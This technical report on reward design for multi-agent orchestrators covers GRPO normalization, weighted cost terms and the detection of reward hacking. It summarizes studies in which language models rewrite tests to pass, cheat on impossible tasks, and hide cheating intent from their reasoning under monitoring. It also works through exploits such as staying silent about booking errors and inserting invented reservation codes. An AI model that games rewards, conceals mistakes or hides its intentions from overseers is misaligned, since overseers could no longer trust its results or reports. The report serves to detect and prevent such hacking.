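When every rollout in a group succeeds, again only the secondary terms can affect the update. Zhu and colleagues compare rollouts in groups of eight. Near the end of training, RetroAgent solved about 90% of its training targets. If each rollout had a 90% chance of success, 43% of groups would contain only successes. If seven of the eight rollouts earn the full 1 point, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65 however far its reward falls below 1. A rollout that completed the route but made one malformed tool call (reward 0.95) therefore gets the same advantage as one that found no route at all (reward −1).

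RetroAgent's reward does not push the agent towards failing quickly, because every ordinary failure earns exactly −1. When all eight runs fail this way, their advantages are zero.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to drop groups that provide little information. Su and colleagues' filter discards any group whose rewards have a standard deviation below 0.1, but whether it removes the all-fail group depends on the size of the step penalty. With the step counts above, a penalty of 0.25 gives a standard deviation of 1.12, so the group stays in training. The filter removes it only when the penalty is below about 0.022. A filter on success alone would remove every all-fail group, but it would discard 81% of the groups in the example, along with anything the orchestrator might have learned from milestones. Groups in which every rollout succeeds are worth keeping because pressure to save money does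 the least harm there.

Another option is to subtract the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so that the weights keep the same relative values in every group, as the Kimi Team and Normann and colleagues do. The orchestrator still learns to fail sooner, but only as strongly as the designer specified. Doubling every weight now doubles the advantages, so the designer may have to adjust the learning rate along with the weights.

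The remaining option is to normalize each term separately and apply the weights afterwards. Liu and colleagues do this in E³-Orch, and they credit the idea to *GDPO*, a 2026 paper by a team that includes several of ToolOrchestra's developers. For each decision that the orchestrator makes, they calculate one advantage for performance, one for cost and one for whether the plan is valid and can run, then add them up:

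advantage = 1.0 × performance advantage + 0.1 × cost advantage + 0.1 × validity advantage

The table compares the three calculations for the step counts above. The middle columns give the difference in advantage between the 4-step and 16-step failures. The last column gives the 12-step success's lead over a failure of the same length. Separate normalization uses weights of 1.0 for success and 0.1 for steps.

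| Method | Step penalty | No rollout succeeds | One rollout succeeds | Lead of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 0.25 | 2.68 | 0.72 | 2.39 |
| Standard GRPO | 0.0025 | 2.68 | 0.007 | 2.31 |
| No division | 0.25 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| No division | 0.0025 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 10 |
| Each term separately | Any | 0.27 | 0.27 | 2.31 |

Separate normalization limits the push towards quick failure to a tenth of its usual size without removing it. E³-Orch's cost term applies whether or not a run succeeds, so when every run fails, the update should still favour the cheaper failures. (This follows from the formula, and Liu and colleagues do not measure it.)

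Adding up the terms before normalizing can also hide differences between groups. Suppose a task has two requirements, worth 1 point each, and GRPO compares two rollouts per group. In the first group, one rollout meets one requirement and the other meets none, so the totals are 1 and 0. In the second, one rollout meets both and the other meets none, so the totals are 2 and 0. The advantages are +1 and −1 in both groups. If GRPO instead normalizes each requirement separately and then adds the results, the better rollout gets +1 in the first group and +2 in the second.

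Liu and colleagues tested this on a trained orchestrator. When they combined the raw rewards and normalized the total, performance fell by 1.3 to 2.0 points across three families of tasks, and token use rose by 5% to 16%. Performance was also slightly lower than when they removed the cost term. This is the only direct comparison in this report of two ways of combining the same reward terms in a trained orchestrator. The reported variation covers only repeated tests, so the size of the difference could change with another training run.

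The weights of 1.0 and 0.1 now compare standard deviations and are no longer exchange rates in the earlier sense. Using one fewer step therefore counts for a lot in a group where the step counts are nearly equal and for little where they vary widely. A designer who wants one visible error to count as much as 36 steps can't express that with separately normalized terms. Each occurrence of a rare event also has more influence than each occurrence of a common one. If one rollout in eight contains a visible error, its error advantage is −2.65, but if four in eight do, each of the four gets −1.

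E³-Orch's performance term involves another, less obvious choice of weights. Liu and colleagues score a decision by the probability that its true success rate is higher than that of a decision with no successes in the same number of attempts, rather than by the share of runs that succeed after it. They calculate this probability from the observed successes, assuming beforehand that all success rates are equally likely.

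| Successes | Share | Performance reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 0% | 0.50 |
| 1 of 4 | 25% | 0.78 |
| 2 of 4 | 50% | 0.92 |
| 4 of 4 | 100% | 0.996 |
| 1 of 1 | 100% | 0.83 |

A single success in four attempts adds 0.28, while going from two successes to four adds 0.08. The formula gives most of the reward for the first success. This suits hard tasks, but it gives the orchestrator less reason to improve a plan that is already fairly reliable. The formula also gives less credit for one success in one attempt than for four in four. Replacing it with the share of attempts that succeed lowered performance by 1.7 to 3.3 points and left token use almost unchanged.

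### ToolOrchestra's reward

In ToolOrchestra, Su and colleagues give each task its own weights instead of choosing a single set. Each task comes with an instruction that describes what the user wants and a matching list of weights between 0 and 1. The orchestrator reads the instruction. One language model wrote these pairs and another checked that they were consistent.

For each rollout, Su and colleagues record the number of calls to each tool, whether the task succeeded (1 or 0), the cost in dollars and the elapsed time. Cost and time enter as negative numbers, so that higher is always better. They then scale every measure against the other rollouts of the same task:

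scaled value = (value − lowest in the group) ÷ (highest − lowest)

If a measure is the same in every rollout, its scaled value is 0. The reward is:

reward = the sum of each scaled value times the user's weight for it, if the task succeeded

reward = 0 otherwise

GRPO turns these rewards into advantages after the filter has removed the groups with near-identical rewards.

This reward is gated, so the orchestrator gains nothing by failing cheaply. But the weights can still lead it to give up a lot of accuracy. If a user gives success, cost and time a weight of 1 each, a cheap, fast success can earn 3 and an expensive, slow one only 1. A cheap, fast plan could then earn more on average while succeeding only slightly more than a third as often.

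Scaling within the group also makes the reward for saving a given amount of money vary between tasks. Saving 1 cent is worth half of the cost term if a task's rollouts cost between 2 and 4 cents, but only a two-hundredth if they cost between 10 cents and $2.10. A single expensive rollout is enough to shrink the reward for savings among the others. With costs of 5, 10, 15 and 205 cents, the scaled values are 1, 0.975, 0.95 and 0, so a rollout that costs three times as much as the cheapest loses only 0.05. Keeping the reward per dollar constant would require dividing by a fixed amount instead, as COLLATOR does with its fixed bounds.

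The filter also interacts with the weights. When every rollout in a group succeeds, the rewards differ only because of the user's other preferences. If the only other preference is cost, with a weight below 0.2, the rewards span less than 0.2. Their standard deviation is then below 0.1, assuming the calculation divides by the number of rollouts, and the filter discards the group. A mild preference for saving money therefore has an effect only when some rollouts fail.

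#### Paying for needless calls

The reward counts calls to preferred tools, so, judging from the formula, it could encourage an orchestrator to make calls it doesn't need. In Su and colleagues' example, an employee with confidential data wants to avoid outside services. The weights for this employee are 1 for local search and for two models the company can run itself, and 0 for everything else, including accuracy, cost and time.

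Suppose four rollouts all succeed and differ only in their number of local searches: 1, 2, 2 and 5. Their rewards are 0, 0.25, 0.25 and 1, and their advantages are −1, −0.33, −0.33 and 1.67. Training would discourage the run that needed one search and reinforce the run that made five. The employee asked the orchestrator to avoid outside services, but the formula rewards it for using local tools more. Rewarding the share of calls that go to preferred tools, rather than the number, would be closer to the request.

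The published averages show no sign of widespread padding. Over three benchmarks, the trained orchestrator made about 8 calls per task, while the untrained models in the same role made between 11 and 15. However, these averages don't isolate tasks with a stated preference for certain tools, where padding would raise the reward. On a separate set of tasks with stated preferences, the trained orchestrator scored 46.7, 68.4 and 79.5 on the three benchmarks, against 40.2, 63.4 and 73.5 for Claude Opus 4.1, the next best. But that score also rises with the number of calls to preferred tools, so a higher score could come from either respecting the user's wishes or making extra calls.

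#### Results against GPT-5

Su and colleagues compared the trained orchestrator with GPT-5 on expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam, or HLE), questions that draw on several Wikipedia articles (FRAMES) and customer-service tasks (τ²-Bench). Basic tools are search, a code interpreter and task-specific functions. The orchestrators could also call other models. Cost and time are averages over HLE and FRAMES.

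| System | HLE | FRAMES | τ²-Bench | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 with basic tools | 35.1 | 74.0 | 77.7 | 30.2 cents | 19.8 min |
| GPT-5 as orchestrator | 21.2 | 57.5 | 62.3 | 17.8 cents | 13.6 min |
| Qwen3-8B as orchestrator, untrained | 30.6 | 68.9 | 72.3 | 27.6 cents | 18.3 min |
| Qwen3-8B as orchestrator, trained | 37.1 | 76.3 | 80.2 | 9.2 cents | 8.2 min |

The trained orchestrator beat GPT-5 with basic tools by 2.0 to 2.5 points at less than a third of the cost. Its lead on τ²-Bench depends on which GPT-5 score you compare it with, because OpenAI reported 84.2 but Su and colleagues could reproduce only 77.7.

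The last two rows give a better measure of the effect of training, because both use the same 8-billion-parameter model and the same tools. Training added 6.5 to 7.9 points and cut the cost by two thirds, so a gated reward with varying weights can produce a better and cheaper orchestrator. It is harder to tell how much of the saving came from the cost term, because Su and colleagues published no comparison with the term removed, and an orchestrator that chooses its sub-agents well might spend less even without that term.

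They also varied the price list from task to task during training. When they tested the orchestrator with prices from a provider it had not seen, it remained the cheapest of the systems they compared and its scores changed by less than half a point.

### Tuning by trial and error

Few teams derive their weights from a ranking. Knox and colleagues asked teams that had published driving papers how they designed their rewards, and all eight that answered described the same process. Each team wrote a weighted sum, trained an agent, looked at what it did, and adjusted the weights or the terms until they were satisfied.

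Weights tuned this way can overfit to the training algorithm and run length that the designer used. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the trial agents. Comparisons between algorithms also become unfair, because the weights favour the algorithm used for tuning. Knox and colleagues accept tuning a shaping reward that is separate from the true reward, and correcting the true reward after a trained agent's behaviour shows that the reward measured the wrong thing.

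Some more recent work on language-model agents reports results for several settings. Zhu and colleagues trained RetroAgent with four versions of its penalties and tested each version on 190 target molecules.

| Penalties | Solved on the first attempt | Solved within 200 model calls |
|---|---|---|
| Calls and depth | 53.3% | 78.6% |
| Calls only | 51.2% | 73.8% |
| Depth only | 50.8% | 74.1% |
| Both, doubled | 48.3% | 75.6% |

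They conclude that performance is not overly sensitive to these values. That seems fair for first attempts, where dropping either penalty changed results by only 2 or 3 points, about as much as they varied between repeated tests. Doubling both penalties had a larger effect, which makes sense because a lightly penalized plan can then earn the same reward as the most heavily penalized one while succeeding only half as often, compared with 75% as often before.

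COLLATOR's orchestrator was more sensitive, losing 8 to 12 points of accuracy when the weight of its token bonus rose from 1.5 to 3. One likely reason is that RetroAgent's penalties begin only after 20 calls or 20 reaction steps, so many successful runs probably incur neither. By contrast, COLLATOR's bonus changes with every token between its two bounds. A threshold like RetroAgent's makes the exact weight less important, as long as the designer knows roughly how much work a successful run usually takes.

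These sweeps cover three or four settings each and don't provide a rule that another team could apply to a different task. In May 2026, Zhang described how to weight reward terms in multi-agent systems as an open question.

Incomplete reporting makes it harder to learn from other teams' choices. Of the ten driving papers that Knox and colleagues examined most closely, only one thoroughly described the reward, the discount, the length of a time step and the conditions that end a run. Such details can change the exchange rates between terms. For example, RetroAgent's depth limit moves the break-even point from 28 faulty turns to 30.

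A team that tunes its weights should compare the trained policies by success rate, cost and visible errors, each measured separately. Total reward isn't comparable across different weights, because a policy trained with a smaller step penalty will score higher even if it behaves identically. The trials also have to run as long as the final training run. In Normann and colleagues' experiments, the possible harm from the round bonus appeared only after the agents had passed their best checkpoints, so a team that stopped its trials there would have missed it.

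## Detecting reward hacking, and the alternatives to hand-set terms

Comparing trial policies on success, cost and errors shows a team which weights worked best, but not whether any of them are safe to optimize, because no set of trials covers every policy that training might reach. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gives a condition under which a reward is safe whatever policy training finds, but almost no hand-written formula meets it.

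### Unhackable rewards

Skalse and colleagues compare two rewards: the proxy that training uses, and the true reward, which measures the true objective. A policy's value is its average total reward. The two rewards are *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies, A and B, in opposite orders:

proxy value of A < proxy value of B, but true value of A > true value of B

If no such pair exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and raising its value can never lower the true value.

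In their example, a robot chooses which of three rooms to clean, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that ignores the kitchen is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. In this example, a designer can safely leave rooms out only if their combined value is no greater than the value of any single room that stays in.

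That result depends on the robot following a fixed plan. A language model gives each action a probability, which makes the condition much harder to meet. Suppose the travel company's true reward is 10 for a correct booking, 0 for handing the request back and −90 for a wrong booking. The original formula, which serves as the proxy, gives these outcomes 11, −0.25 and −4, so both rewards rank them in the same order. But an orchestrator that books correctly 60% of the time and wrongly 40% of the time averages 5 on the proxy and −30 on the true reward. The proxy therefore ranks it above handing every request back, when the true reward ranks it far below. The same reversal occurs for any orchestrator that books every request and is right between 25% and 90% of the time.

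Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If every stochastic policy is possible, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same value. The result still holds if we consider only policies that score close to the maximum on the proxy, or only policies that are nearly deterministic.

If the set of policies is finite, however, and at least two of them behave differently, then every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the designer's formula is such a proxy, but with a short list of fixed policies, the designer can at least compare every pair.

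The definition is strict, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge. It counts any reversed pair, including pairs that training would never reach, and a hackable reward doesn't always lead to hacking. The proofs also cover only environments with finitely many states and actions. In practice, a reward formula can't guarantee good behaviour, so the team has to check the trained policy before deploying it.

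*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is easier to test. Given a proxy that correlates with the true reward under some base policy, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. For an orchestrator, the natural base policy is the same model before reinforcement learning. This definition would miss an orchestrator that improved overall but also learned to cancel and rebook reservations for extra points.

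### Capability and hacking

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, studied when flawed rewards do harm. They wrote nine flawed rewards for four simulated environments (traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and an Atari game) and trained agents of varying capability, mainly by changing network size. With five of the nine rewards, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those five, it fell suddenly when the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour.

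In one traffic simulation, the designers wanted short commutes but rewarded high average speed. Smaller policy networks let a car merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Larger ones stopped the car on the ramp, so the more numerous cars on the highway never had to slow down. This raised the average speed but also lengthened the average commute.

Hacking occurred even when the proxy and the true reward were strongly positively correlated, so a high correlation on early rollouts does not rule it out.

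Four of the nine rewards measured the right things but weighted them wrongly. True reward fell as the networks grew for only one of these four, compared with four of the five that measured the wrong thing or measured it in too few places. The sample is small, and longer training lowered true reward in another of the misweighted cases, but the results suggest that a designer should check what each term measures before adjusting its weight.

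Those agents were small networks trained from scratch. For language models, size seems to be a poorer guide. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained eight open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on arithmetic puzzles they could also pass by cheating. With reinforcement learning alone, two models learned to cheat, one with 3 billion parameters and one with 7 billion.

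The other six models learned to solve more puzzles without cheating, so Khalifa and colleagues first trained them to imitate about 15,600 runs by OpenAI's o4-mini and then repeated the reinforcement learning. About 1.2% of those runs were cheats. After this training, two of the larger models cheated in 80% to 90% of attempts at their peak, while Llama-3.1-8B still almost never did. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, but one of them reached about 80% when the researchers raised the share of cheats in the imitation data to between 5% and 20%.

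This matters for orchestrators because several, including ParaManager and Uno-Orchestra, also learn from successful runs before reinforcement learning. If the check that selects those runs accepts a few hacks, the orchestrator may already have learned them when reinforcement learning begins.

### Tests before and during training

Logging each reward term separately is the easiest way to detect reward hacking. If the travel desk's orchestrator learns the rebooking cycle, its total reward rises from 11 to 14. The logs show that the milestone term has risen by 6 points, the step term has fallen by 3, and the success bonus hasn't changed, so none of the improvement comes from booking more trips.

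Under GRPO, a team can divide up the advantage in the same way. For each term, it subtracts the group's mean from the rollout's value and divides by the standard deviation of the group's total rewards. The results add up to the rollout's advantage. In the group where three rollouts failed after 20 steps and one gave up after four, the early quitter's advantage was 1.73. The step penalty contributed +2.31 and the milestones −0.58, so the step penalty is training the orchestrator to quit.

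It also helps to log quantities that aren't in the reward formula. Zhang notes that when a judge scores messages, agents learn to write longer ones, which a log of message lengths would reveal. Zhang also warns that a judge from the same model family as the policy can drift along with it, making its scores uninformative; logging those scores won't reveal the drift.

To catch that kind of drift, the team needs a measure of success that isn't part of the reward. The travel desk could ask the airline the next day whether each ticket is valid. That may be too slow to do for every rollout, but a sample is enough. If 5% of apparent successes are hacks, a random sample of 59 has a 95% chance of including at least one. If only 1% are hacks, the sample has to be 299 for the same chance.

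*AgentOrch* (2026) shows why such a measure is necessary. It describes using GRPO to train models to write complete workflows, with a five-component reward that compares each workflow with a reference version. The reward is calculated without running the workflow, so a rising reward shows only that the workflows look more like the references. Finding out whether they work requires running them.

The warning sign of reward hacking is a reward that keeps rising while a measure of success outside the reward levels off or falls. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiments, true success stopped improving or dropped when cheating became established.

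A more direct test is to include tasks that no honest agent can complete. Khalifa and colleagues cite ImpossibleBench, a coding benchmark by Zhong and colleagues (2025) on which every pass is evidence of cheating. Leading models cheated on up to 76% of the tasks in its realistic variants. For the travel desk, designers could add a request for a flight on a route that no airline serves, and investigate any rollout on that request that earns the success bonus.

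Reading the orchestrator's reasoning can also help detect reward hacking, but it is not always reliable. According to Khalifa and colleagues, Baker and colleagues (2025) found that a model with access to its test files first rewrote the tests openly. Under stronger optimization pressure, it learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning while still cheating at a high rate.

Comparing the trained policy with a trusted one is also unreliable. Pan and colleagues measured how much each policy's actions differed from those of a policy people had judged acceptable. Their detectors spotted some kinds of hacking well, but each scored barely above chance or below it on at least one of the five tasks.

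To find out what a term does, a team can remove it, train again and compare the outside measures. With four terms, this takes five training runs, and each must be repeated with different random seeds to separate the term's effect from chance. In Normann and colleagues' test of their round bonus, for example, an apparent loss of 8 points was hard to distinguish from noise. Rescoring old rollouts without the term takes almost no compute and shows which rankings would change, but it doesn't show what a new orchestrator would learn.

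#### Scoring bad policies by hand

A designer can find some loopholes before training by writing down a few bad policies, pairing each with an honest alternative, and calculating both scores. The table shows these scores for the travel desk. The revised weights lower the reward per milestone from 1 to 0.4 and raise the penalty per visible error from 4 to 9. The success bonus stays at 10 and the step penalty at 0.25.

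| Bad policy | Honest alternative | Original weights: bad, honest | Revised weights: bad, honest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quits at once | Attempts a hard trip and succeeds 10% of the time | −0.25, −1.6 | −0.25, −2.9 |
| Cancels and rebooks six times, then finishes | Books directly | 14, 11 | 8.6, 9.2 |
| Sends one search request that starts sixty queries | Sends three narrow requests | 11.5, 11 | 9.7, 9.2 |
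| Says nothing about a wrong hotel night | Tells the traveller | 11, 6.75 | 9.2, −0.05 |

(A failed attempt at the hard trip takes 20 steps and reaches two milestones. The last row assumes that neither the success check nor the grader notices the wrong night.)

With the original weights, all four bad policies earn more reward than the intended behavior. The revised weights fix only the rebooking cycle, and they strengthen the incentive to stay silent about a mistake. Gating the step penalty would remove the incentive to quit, and penalizing the orchestrator for sub-agents' work would remove the incentive to run the oversized search. A grader that finds more hidden errors would weaken the incentive to stay silent.

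Running each script through the real environment and grader can reveal software flaws that these calculations from the formula can't. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) lists six categories of reward hacking, including tampering with the reward mechanism and exploiting bugs in the environment. A designer could write a script for each, though this would find only the loopholes that somebody thought to look for. One script might put an invented reservation code into the record and stop. If the success check and the reservation milestone both accept the code, the script scores 10.5 under the original weights, more than an honest booking that takes 11 steps.

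### Penalizing detected hacks

A team that can detect a hack can penalize it during training. Khalifa and colleagues tested this with a version of the game Countdown in which they could tell exactly which successes were real. In Countdown, a player combines given numbers by arithmetic to reach a target, using each number once. Their version puts the puzzle in two files, one for the solution and one with the test that checks it. The model can edit both, so it can solve the puzzle, change the target to a number it can reach, or rewrite the test so that any solution passes.

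The proxy reward is 1 if the test passes. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original puzzle. A hack is a run with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. The penalized version pays:

- 1 for a pass that solves the puzzle
- 1 − *p* for a pass that doesn't
- 0 for a fail

Khalifa and colleagues tried penalties *p* of 0.25, 0.50 and 0.75 on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had cheated in 96% of test runs after imitation and unpenalized reinforcement learning. All three penalties brought cheating below 20%, with larger penalties working better, and the model kept getting better at solving puzzles. When they told the model not to touch the test, cheating fell faster, but true success settled near 40% with a mild instruction and dropped to zero with a strict one.

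Penalizing edits to the puzzle files also reduced hard-coding, a different way of cheating, on ordinary programming problems. A GPT-5-nano monitor, which agreed moderately to substantially with human annotators, flagged a solution as a hack if it passed the visible tests by copying their values or returning a fixed answer. On HumanEval, hacks fell from 38% of passing solutions without a penalty to 15% with the largest penalty. On LeetCodeDataset, they fell from 14% to 3%. But the original model's rate on HumanEval was only 3%, so even the model trained with the largest penalty cheated about five times as often as it had before this training.

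One possible reason is that a hack still earned at least 0.25 and a failure earned nothing, so cheating was still the best policy for a puzzle the model couldn't solve. If a group of eight rollouts has one hack and seven failures, the hack gets an advantage of 2.65 at all three penalties. The size of the penalty matters when the group also has honest successes. In an invented group with two honest successes, three hacks and three failures, each hack gets an advantage of +0.52 with a penalty of 0.25 and −0.24 with a penalty of 0.75. (This ignores the small formatting reward in the real experiment.) A penalty above 1 would make cheating worse than failing, but Khalifa and colleagues didn't test one.

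The formula above uses the true reward, which normally requires checking whether every solution is correct. Khalifa and colleagues point out that a tamper detector is enough in their environment, because a wrong solution can pass only if the model changed something it wasn't supposed to. An automatic comparison of the files would show that change.

An orchestrator's hacks are often harder to recognize. If a sub-agent enters a made-up reservation code in the correct field, a check for improper file changes won't catch it. The travel desk would have to confirm the code with the airline, and if it could do that for every rollout, it could use the airline's answer as its success check. A penalty for hacking is therefore most useful when recognizing a cheat takes less work than recognizing a correct result.

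Removing the cheats from the imitation data worked even better than the penalties. Cheating then stayed near zero throughout reinforcement learning, and true success reached about 78%, the highest of any method compared. This requires an exact check of correctness, but only once, on a fixed set of runs.

### Rewarding only the outcome

The simplest alternative to hand-set terms is to drop them. *MAS-Orchestra* (2026) describes training an orchestrator with GRPO and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The Conductor used a similar reward with only one addition, credit for correct format. Nielsen and colleagues report that it learned to engineer prompts and refine earlier answers without any reward for either.

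Rewarding only task success works best when the success check is reliable, the orchestrator already succeeds fairly often, and the system itself limits the resources a run can use. The Conductor met all three conditions because its questions had checkable answers, its sub-agents were strong, and its plans had at most five steps. With this reward, the orchestrator can exploit only the success check.

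An outcome-only reward has two main weaknesses, which lead designers to add other terms. It doesn't measure cost or conduct, and it provides little training signal when success is rare. Training also slows when the orchestrator succeeds almost every time, because a group of attempts that all succeed has no differences in reward to learn from. At a success rate of 95%, about 66% of groups of eight attempts contain only successes.

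### Learning the reward from past runs

Another option is to train a model to score the orchestrator's work. *Reward Modeling for Multi-Agent Orchestration* (Tsang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) proposes one such reward model, OrchRM. It learns from pairs of orchestrations, one better and one worse, constructed from the intermediate results of multi-agent runs without human labels.

OrchRM uses the Bradley-Terry method, which gives each orchestration a score and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

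probability that A is better than B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(score of B − score of A))

A lead of 1 means a 73% chance of being better, and a lead of 2 means an 88% chance. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded winners as probable as possible.

The trained model scores an orchestration directly, so the sub-agents don't have to run every time the orchestrator needs a reward. By comparison, the outcome reward model in *MASPRM* (2025) scores only completed transcripts, so all the agents have to finish first. Tsang and colleagues report that OrchRM cut token use in training by a factor of up to ten, and most of that reduction comes from running the sub-agents less often. They also report that it raised accuracy by up to 8% in test-time scaling, which spends extra computation while the system is in use, for example by generating several plans and keeping the one with the highest score. The gains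 held for mathematics, web-based questions and questions that require several connected facts. Tsang and colleagues describe the preprint as work in progress.

A learned reward is most attractive when sub-agent runs are expensive and the team has many past runs to learn from. But it is still a proxy, and Skalse and colleagues conclude that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable. Training on a reward model's scores will push the orchestrator toward plans that the model rates too highly, and if the sub-agents never run, nothing in training will show that those plans fail.

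GRPO can also amplify noise in a learned reward. When four rollouts all succeed under a simple outcome reward, they tie and the group has no effect, but a learned reward almost never produces an exact tie. If it gives three equally good plans 0.50 and a fourth 0.51, the fourth gets an advantage of 1.73, even if the difference is only noise. Su and colleagues' rule of discarding groups with similar rewards would help, as would running the sub-agents on a sample of the highest-scoring plans.

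### Setting a limit instead of a weight

A designer may know how much an orchestrator can spend, or how many errors are acceptable, but not what weight would enforce that limit. In constrained training, the designer sets the limit and the algorithm finds the weight. Skalse and colleagues mention this as a possible alternative to ordinary reward optimization but don't analyse it. As of May 2026, Zhang had found no multi-agent method that adjusted its reward weights automatically during training, so what follows is based on the formula rather than on trained orchestrators.

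The reward has one penalty with an adjustable weight λ, called a multiplier:

reward = success bonus − λ × cost

After each batch of rollouts:

new λ = old λ + *η* × (average cost − limit), but never below 0

Here *η* sets how quickly the multiplier λ changes, and the cost can be money, steps or visible errors. Suppose the travel desk accepts a visible error in 1% of trips, λ starts at 4 and *η* is 50. An error rate of 5% in the first batch raises λ to 6, and a rate of 3% in the next raises it to 7. If the rate then falls to 0.5%, λ drops to 6.75. The penalty grows while the error rate is above 1% and shrinks when it is below, because the orchestrator is then more careful than it needs to be.

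This suits a company that already has a budget or a maximum error rate and can measure it accurately. Rare errors are hard to measure accurately. If the true error rate is 1%, the rate measured in a batch of 200 rollouts has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, so the multiplier would often respond to sampling noise. The multiplier also responds only to recorded errors, so it gives the orchestrator the same reason to hide mistakes as a fixed penalty does.

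If the orchestrator can't meet the limit while still attempting the task, λ keeps rising until the best policy is to refuse every request, because that produces no booking errors. The designer therefore needs to set a maximum for λ or a minimum success rate.

The multiplier λ can also swing back and forth. Suppose a careful plan takes 16 steps and succeeds 90% of the time, and a quick one takes 4 steps and succeeds 60% of the time. With a success bonus of 10, the careful plan is better when λ is below 0.25, and the quick plan is better above that. If the limit is an average of 10 steps, the orchestrator has to use each plan half the time, but no value of λ makes that mixture better than both plans. Real tasks vary in difficulty, which would reduce the swings, because the orchestrator could use the careful plan where it helps most.

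Standard GRPO interferes here as it does with fixed weights, because λ cancels out of the advantages when every rollout in a group fails.

An average limit also permits an occasional run that costs a hundred times too much. To prevent this, the system must stop any run that reaches a fixed maximum, as Uno-Orchestra does after eight turns. A hard stop needs no multiplier and works for steps and money, which the system can count during the run. It doesn't work for errors found only after the run ends, such as a booking mistake that a traveller discovers at the airport.

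### Do heavily shaped rewards gain less?

Zhang's survey raises the possibility that extra reward terms do more harm than good. Among the methods it covers, MALT and SHARP, which use many extra terms, typically had smaller reported gains over their own baselines than Dr. MAS and Puppeteer, which use few. A possible explanation is that each added term gives the agents something else to exploit, while only the task outcome is checked against a known correct answer. Zhang calls this a hypothesis and notes that the methods can't be compared directly.

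The evidence for the hypothesis is weak, so it is only a reason for caution. The evidence comes from four named methods, and a method's gain over its own baseline depends heavily on how good that baseline was. Teams may also add more terms when a task is difficult, so the difficulty could explain both the extra terms and the smaller gains. A term that cuts cost can also be worthwhile even if it doesn't improve accuracy.

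Experiments that change the reward within a single system are more informative, and their results are mixed. Accuracy fell when Yuan and colleagues removed ParaManager's diversity bonus. Removing the cost term from *E³-Orch* had little effect on performance but made runs much more expensive. In COLLATOR, a token bonus reduced token use with almost no loss of accuracy until its weight became too large. In these three systems, the effect depended on the term and its weight, which a count of reward terms doesn't capture.

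A proper test would train the same orchestrator on the same tasks with the same amount of computation, once on the outcome alone and once with each extra term added separately. It would need several random seeds and a measure of success that is not part of the reward. It should include both easy and hard tasks, because extra terms can help most when success is rare, which is also when they have the most influence under GRPO.
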